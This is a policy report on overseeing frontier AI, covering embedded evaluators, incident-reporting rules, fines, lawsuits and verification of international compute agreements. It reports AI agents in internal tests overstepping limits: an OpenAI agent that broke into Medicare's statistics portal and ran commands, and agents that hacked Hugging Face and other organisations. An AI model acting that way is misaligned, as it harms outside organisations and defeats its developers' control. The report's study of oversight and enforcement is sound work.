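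Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits everyday failures of deployed AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing a frontier model. Insurers could learn what made boilers dangerous because boilers exploded often enough. A levy seems better for catastrophic risks, although there is little evidence on alternative payment models in any industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models, but wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

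### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, with access close to that of employees. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are among those who signed. The letter sets five conditions:

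1. **Independence.** AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Evaluators keep editorial control, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. **More than one view.** Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
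4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from vengeful lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments would see, and can talk to employees one to one.

The first condition is looser than AAL-3 because it still allows a developer to pay its evaluators a fixed fee. The fifth makes an exception for customers' sensitive data. This is reasonable on privacy grounds, but an evaluator may need to see real conversations to find out whether anyone is bypassing the safeguards against biological misuse. The developer could provide a sample with names removed, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to choose the sample fairly.

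GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which shares several authors with the paper on access levels, recommends starting with AI agents that developers use internally. Evaluators would examine how the company monitors these agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. They would work continuously, report in detail at least every quarter, and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns. That route matters more than the quarterly reports for a breach like the one in July.

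Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone does not prove anything. An evaluator with staff-level access can read thousands of internal messages and still have no basis for telling the public that a model is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every internal agent. The evaluator could then list the agents, check a sample against the monitoring records, and report any that are missing. Agreeing in advance what would count as failure makes it harder for either side to reinterpret the result afterwards.

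Outside evaluators had already done some work of this kind. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also saw an unredacted version of one safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. When METR analyzed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used private information from OpenAI about the capabilities the company expected next.

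METR published its frontier risk report in May 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum lists it as an early use of AEF-1. Apollo Research cites it to support the claim that many risks depend as much on the controls and habits around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, as on the model itself.

The September promises were still at an early stage at the end of the month. Apollo said it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, and some companies had published principles for outside assessment. Apollo also warned that the arrangement might "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

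Governments could in principle embed their own teams in developers. A writer in Tech Policy Press who helped set up the American government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 says that NIST needed to do this, but that its small team lacked the money and access. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and partly so that no single institution controls all the oversight.

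### Too few qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI for independent groups and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. They thought the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but had nowhere near the capacity to audit every developer at the highest level.

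Security and accounting firms know how to run an audit but rarely have the specialist knowledge, so a lead auditor could hire experts for each part and take responsibility for the whole audit. Another option, which the paper suggests, is to train graduate students and academics who already have many of the technical skills.

Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and often still own shares. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company, but letting recent employees take narrow technical roles if they disclose their interests. This seems tolerable for a few years, if the audit report lists these people and what they did.

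Auditors may also fear being sued by their clients. A small non-profit that publishes a damaging report could face a lawsuit from a company with thousands of times its budget, so it might avoid auditing the riskiest developers. Lawmakers could protect auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. The protection has to be narrow, or an incompetent auditor and the developer could both escape responsibility for the same harm.

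The European Commission has started to consider who should qualify as an independent external evaluator. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

### From promises to legal duties

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In California, SB 813 covers outside assessment and AB 1405 covers a registry of AI auditors. A registry would help developers and foreign governments find auditors, but to show that those auditors are competent, it would need entry requirements and a way to remove those who do bad work. That would make it closer to the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues want.

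At the federal level, the United States has only a voluntary commitment. In the White House Accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. That wording could cover anything from a three-week AAL-1 review to a permanent team inside the company. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that American policymakers, companies and campaigners are increasingly calling for independent assessment.

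More audits will not necessarily make anyone safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A developer could commission a shallow review of its safest product and then cite that review after an accident. The danger increases if the law rewards such audits. Brundage and colleagues say that giving developers broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

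A yearly audit is frequent enough to check management and safety culture, which change slowly, but a company may release several models between audits and change its filters far more often. Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, automatic monitoring of things that change daily, and audit conclusions that lapse when the facts behind them change.

Lawmakers who want a useful audit could set a minimum assurance level in law, specify which events trigger a new review, and have the regulator choose the auditor. They would still need to decide what criteria the auditor uses. If the auditor checks a developer only against its own safety framework, a developer with lax thresholds could pass every year.

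## Incident reporting, penalties and other means of enforcement

Between audits, authorities usually learn of a failure because the developer tells them. The EU's Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to report serious incidents, but they don't agree on what counts as serious or on how quickly a report is due. Kodama and Chen set out the European and Californian rules:

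| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
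| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

From January 2027, New York will require reports of similar incidents within 72 hours.

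Most of California's incident categories require that someone has been hurt. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network without hurting anyone might fit none of them, but could still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but this starting point also means that a developer that rarely checks its agents' logs will have fewer incidents to report.

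After its first report, a signatory to the Code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, even if its investigation is unfinished. It must then file a final report within 60 days of the resolution, covering the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, then read parts of internal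 program files and created a small test file.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as calling the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

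None of the three sets of rules clearly required OpenAI to report sooner. New York's law was not yet in force. The breach did not meet SB 53's criteria for harm, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The only SB 53 category that might apply is a model deceiving its developer, but published accounts describe an agent getting past the portal's defences rather than tricking OpenAI. If the breach had counted, a report would have been due by 27 August.

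Counting from 12 August, the EU's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches would have expired on 17 August. However, Australian officials rated the breach as low impact, so it may not have been "serious". It is also doubtful that the AI Act covers the breach, because it happened during an internal test and affected a server in Australia.

Even if either rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to authorities in California or the EU, not in Australia. The reporting duties that Kodama and Chen describe don't require a developer to tell the organisation that its model broke into. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, although the government plans to introduce one in 2027.

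Australia set up a taskforce to review the breach, consider whether anyone had committed a crime, and decide whether existing law was adequate. Marles said early on that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". The most detailed evidence since then is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released on 23 November. They concern how officials handled OpenAI's report, not whether OpenAI broke the law.

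The messages show that the government also lost time. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

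The prime minister's office found out about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the government, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A 15-day deadline would have shortened the delay by two weeks. Removing the rest would have required closer monitoring by OpenAI and a contact in Canberra who was expecting such reports.

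### What regulators can demand and how much they can fine

The EU's AI Office can escalate in stages, starting with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false or incomplete answers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the office can also require corrective steps.

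According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

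In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to report an incident or follow the company's own safety framework, and making false statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

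### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers in dealings with the office.

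The office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, asking about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission had at that stage only asked for information and had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a sanction.

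The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

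*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office was still gathering information on 24 November. It also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary, and to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it about compute and test results. It would be unreasonable to expect a new regulator to have issued a fine within four months, but an independent evaluation of a model would show that the office can check a developer's answers.

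The Commission may first have to show that the Act applies. Some lawyers say its exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepted that the rules don't apply during testing but said they do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This reading makes practical sense, because a model that is attacking another company's servers is no longer just being tested. But it stretches the text, since OpenAI never put its internal research model on the market. It also makes the law's coverage depend on where an escaped agent happens to go. The same failure by OpenAI would be covered if the agent attacked a company that serves European customers, but probably not if it attacked Medicare.

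### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that is weighing only money if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and imposes the fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the company gains from the violation.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could gain $200 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model a month early. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. The fine deters the developer only if the probability of having to pay it is greater than 200/600, or one in three.

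| Fine | Chance of detection needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|
| $600 million (the EU maximum) | More than 33% |
| $300 million (half the EU maximum) | More than 67% |
| $120 million (a fifth of the EU maximum) | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $1 million (California's maximum for one violation) | Even certain detection is not enough |

California could charge a developer with many violations, but outweighing this gain would take more than 200, each certain to be detected and penalized at the maximum. In New York it would take 68. The state penalties are large enough to make a company file its paperwork on time, since filing costs little, but far too small to change its decision about when to release a major model.

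Nobody knows the real chance of detection. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, and the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers. The chance of detecting a violation that a developer is trying to hide is probably lower than one in three.

The calculation leaves out things that matter to companies, such as lost customers, legal costs and the threat of losing access to the European market. Companies also don't choose to have their agents escape, so a fine can only influence earlier choices, such as how much to spend on monitoring.

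A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds makes its own punishment more likely. The penalty for hiding an incident should therefore be much higher than the penalty for one the developer reports promptly. California treats failure to report as a violation in itself, but caps the penalty at $1 million, the same as for other violations.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance of detection because they see things that regulators don't. SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A broader California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of a statute, including SB 53. A large developer must give monthly updates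 on its investigation to anyone who reports through its anonymous internal channel.

SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include foreign governments. If an OpenAI employee had warned the Australian government in August, that provision would not clearly have protected them, though it would have protected an employee who told the California Attorney General about a qualifying danger.

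Employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026. This does little to protect someone employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract, but the Code's signatories have promised not to retaliate against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities.

Outsiders can make accusations too, but they have less information. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

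### Lawsuits

The toughest action against a frontier developer so far relies on much older law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and then issued a subpoena. In his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release.

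Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He described the breach as one of 80 known incidents. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

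OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about what happened. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a developer that is caught loses its gain, G, as well as paying the fine, F, the penalty deters when the chance of detection, p, is greater than G / (F + G). In the example above, this lowers the required chance of detection from 33% to 25%. With a fine of only $1 million, however, the required chance is still over 99%, because developers that escape detection keep their profits.

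Ordinary claims for damages depend on how much harm someone has suffered, so they are poorly suited to near misses. Medicare, for example, would struggle to show a large loss from the June breach. A public nuisance claim suits these cases better because it can address the danger itself, but California will have to persuade the court that careless testing inside a company is a public nuisance.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over risks to ChatGPT users. The claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and civil penalties could reach $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would go well beyond anything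 in SB 53. Federal regulators may also act. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers.

California has also used its power over charities. OpenAI began as a non-profit and needed to settle the state's concerns when it restructured in 2025. The California Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state obtained concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety. The state did not have to prove wrongdoing to get them, but few other developers will need its consent in the same way.

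### Insurers, customers and investors

Private companies can pressure a developer without proving that it broke a law, but in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the reported pressure has come mainly from governments.

An insurer could refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, until the developer isolates its test environments properly. But boiler insurers could learn from a long record of accidents, which frontier AI lacks. An insurer also cares mainly about the losses it has to pay for, which in a catastrophe could be a small part of the total.

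Investors can make funding conditional on better safety practices, and they have good reason to worry about lawsuits and lost markets. But they also profit when a developer releases a strong model before its competitors, which gives them a reason not to demand safety practices that would delay a release.

Large customers, including governments, could require a developer by contract to notify them of incidents within a few days, through a named contact. A contract can set stricter terms than SB 53 and doesn't need a new law. However, it protects only the customer that signed it, and a developer's AI agents can break into the systems of organisations that aren't its customers.

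## How states could check compliance in countries they do not trust

California can subpoena OpenAI, and the European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell models in the EU. Neither has that power over a laboratory working for a rival government. An audit report from that government would be weak evidence of compliance, because the government could have chosen the auditor. Brundage and colleagues designed their top assurance level, AAL-4, to satisfy readers with this degree of distrust, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they consider it not yet feasible.

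The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that lets each side see that the other is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Most of the difficulty comes from trying to do both at once.

### What there is to check

Suppose two rivals agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP unless it passes certain safety tests. Each would want to know three things about the other:

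- whether it is secretly running a large training run, either in a hidden data centre or in a known one that claims to be doing something else
- whether it trained its declared models as it said, and whether they pass the tests
- whether the safeguards are still in place months later, on every copy in use.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the problem down in a similar way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND. They point out that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will do it where it is least likely to get caught. Even excellent inspections of declared data centres achieve little if the government can easily hide another one.

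Checking safeguards over time is particularly hard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors would have to know about and monitor every running copy of the model. The report, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, suggests keeping the weights inside one secure data centre and watching it closely. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Measuring what frontier models can do is also still difficult, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report. Inspectors could therefore confirm that they had tested the right model and still not know whether it was dangerous.

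The main methods differ a good deal in how much they expose and how ready they are:

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres | Nothing alone, but they give inspectors a list to check | Location and size of sites | Yes |
| Supply-chain records | New chips that go missing after manufacture | Sales and customers | Partly |
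| Satellite images and power records | Sites above about 10 MW | Very little | Yes, if nobody is hiding the site |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips, signs of tampering | Layout and equipment, possibly more | Yes |
| Checks of what chips are computing | Secret or falsely described training | Models and data, unless special technology protects them | Not against a determined state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any violation | Whatever the person knows | Yes, with uncertain results |

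### A large training run in chips and megawatts

Assume that one AI chip does 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chip does about 3.5×10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5×10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 MW continuously.

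*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but needs a row of large cooling towers or chillers beside it. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW from satellite images but missed all four below that size. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

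Electricity records can narrow the search, if the power companies cooperate. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock, so a steady 10 MW load does not identify an AI data centre.

The method weakens quickly when the run is slower, more spread out or more efficient:

| Run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP at one site in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
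| The same run over a year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| The same run in 90 days, split between ten sites | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| An equally capable model two years later, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP at one site in 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW |

The last row shows the limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI propose for an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict training. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing it, because the cooling units on a data centre of around 1 MW look like those on a hospital or a supermarket.

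Even the first row is less safe than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centres, nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000-chip run. Their pessimism here is more convincing because they consider hardware controls a promising way to enforce an agreement.

Spreading a training run across several sites also gives the cheat more sites to hide. If each of ten small sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one would be discovered would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

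### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips or their main components. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

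Each new chip could get an entry in a registry, and inspectors could follow it from the factory to a monitored data centre. China also makes AI chips, so the system would need inspectors in Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, because it would be too big and complex.

The larger gap is the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It has linked only 15% of the total to particular data centres, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. The run in the example needs about 30,000 chips, so a million could support some thirty runs like it.

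Both sides of an agreement would first have to declare what they own. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. But a declaration makes those checks much easier. If inspectors find 5,000 chips that are not on the list, they have found a violation and need not prove what the chips were computing. Governments have accepted this kind of exposure before. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

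Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Inside the data centre

Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras right away if governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates site inspections as "currently deployable" but adds that they are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspections also confirm only that the chips are there, since a rack looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

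States could find out what the chips are doing in three main ways. The most detailed method uses security features inside the chip, which would let it run only approved system software and log its work. Both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, and China has reason to worry about hidden weaknesses in an American design.

A second approach is to attach a device that records the data passing between chips and compares it with what the data centre declared. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version, a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, so that the two sides do not need a processor they both trust.

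In the third approach, inspectors estimate the total work from measurements such as power use, then rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether they give the declared results. If the genuine jobs account for all of the work, none of it went to a secret run. The method is limited by its precision, since an error of 5% across 640,000 chips is equivalent to 32,000 chips, enough for the whole run in the example. By early 2025, frontier development was already approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues.

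States could also make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical proposals. However, it suits only data centres that do not need to train large models.

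Rerunning jobs and testing models both require access to the weights, which neither side will hand over. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center". Both countries would inspect its hardware and software before use. One would then load its model and the other its tests, and only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would come out. The small trials by UK AISI and Anthropic used similar technology, but Baker and colleagues expect the version in current chips to be hackable.

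Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. The five years start when governments begin that effort, so the estimate does not mean that the tools will be ready in 2030. Baker and colleagues give no date but agree that a state could evade the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

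### People who know

A secret run with tens of thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. A whistleblower can report that an undeclared run is taking place without handing over code. Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Employees of a state laboratory might face treason charges for talking to foreign inspectors, so an agreement would have to protect them explicitly, and they would have to trust that protection. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share it without revealing how they got it, which makes it a poor basis for a public accusation.

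### What nuclear inspectors measure

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. IAEA inspectors keep accounts of the material that moves through each declared facility. They also visit sites, review remote surveillance, take environmental samples and study satellite images.

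Arms control inspections rely on physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one in this way.

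AI models also differ from uranium in that anyone with the weights can copy them, so a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors has not proved that it has no other copy. The compute needed for a given capability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same.

Chips resemble uranium much more than AI models do. They are scarce, hard to make and countable, and they cannot be copied, so the IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material could work for them. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could make blocking an inspection a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what was being hidden.

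### Whether verification is worth attempting

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". In his view, nobody could check whether China was keeping its promises on AI, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Small data centres in particular are easy to hide, which supports his case. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a second problem. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run them on a few chips and strip out the safeguards, and no inspector can find every copy. This matters more because Chinese companies are promoting open models around the world. An agreement could require tests before publication, but it could not guarantee that a published model keeps its safeguards.

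Inspectors and monitoring devices could also be used to steal secrets from a frontier data centre, which holds the developer's most valuable ones and perhaps military ones. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Baker and colleagues worry that the verification system itself could be abused, for example if one government used a verification device to switch off another's chips. They would require several parties to approve any such step.

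The usual reply is that verification can miss some violations as long as it makes a large one too risky to attempt. As an invented example, suppose satellite images have a 10% chance of exposing a secret training run, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 30% chance. If these chances are independent, the run has a 56% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). The violating state could then face sanctions or lose its supply of chips, and its rival could resume training. A government might not take that risk for a lead of a few months. However, a disciplined state that controls its press and workforce could lower all three chances of detection.

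This reply works better for some dangers than for others. Small violations matter less if the fear is that a rival will race ahead, because a training run small enough to hide will usually produce a model behind the frontier. But such a model may still be capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a given capability forever, and see its role as giving governments time to prepare defences.

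Sacks is right that rules on what chips compute cannot be verified yet. If he means that nothing can be verified, he is wrong, because inspectors could count chips at declared sites as soon as both governments allowed it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

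Governments sometimes begin with rules that are hard to check. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work.

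A chip registry would be a more practical start, and the countries where the chips and their components are made could set one up before anyone agrees on a limit for training. The longer they wait, the more chips will be sold without a record, and inspectors may later have to find them.

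## What governments and companies have agreed so far

Governments have mostly signed declarations of principle, and companies have made promises about their own conduct. No existing agreement would let a foreign inspector into a data centre to count chips. The table compares who signed each text, what they promised and by when, who can check, and what happens if a promise is broken.

| Agreement | Signatories | Main promise | Who can check | Deadline | After a breach |
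|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Work together to understand frontier risks | Nobody | None | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and halt if risks exceed them | Anyone can see whether a framework exists | February 2025 | Criticism |
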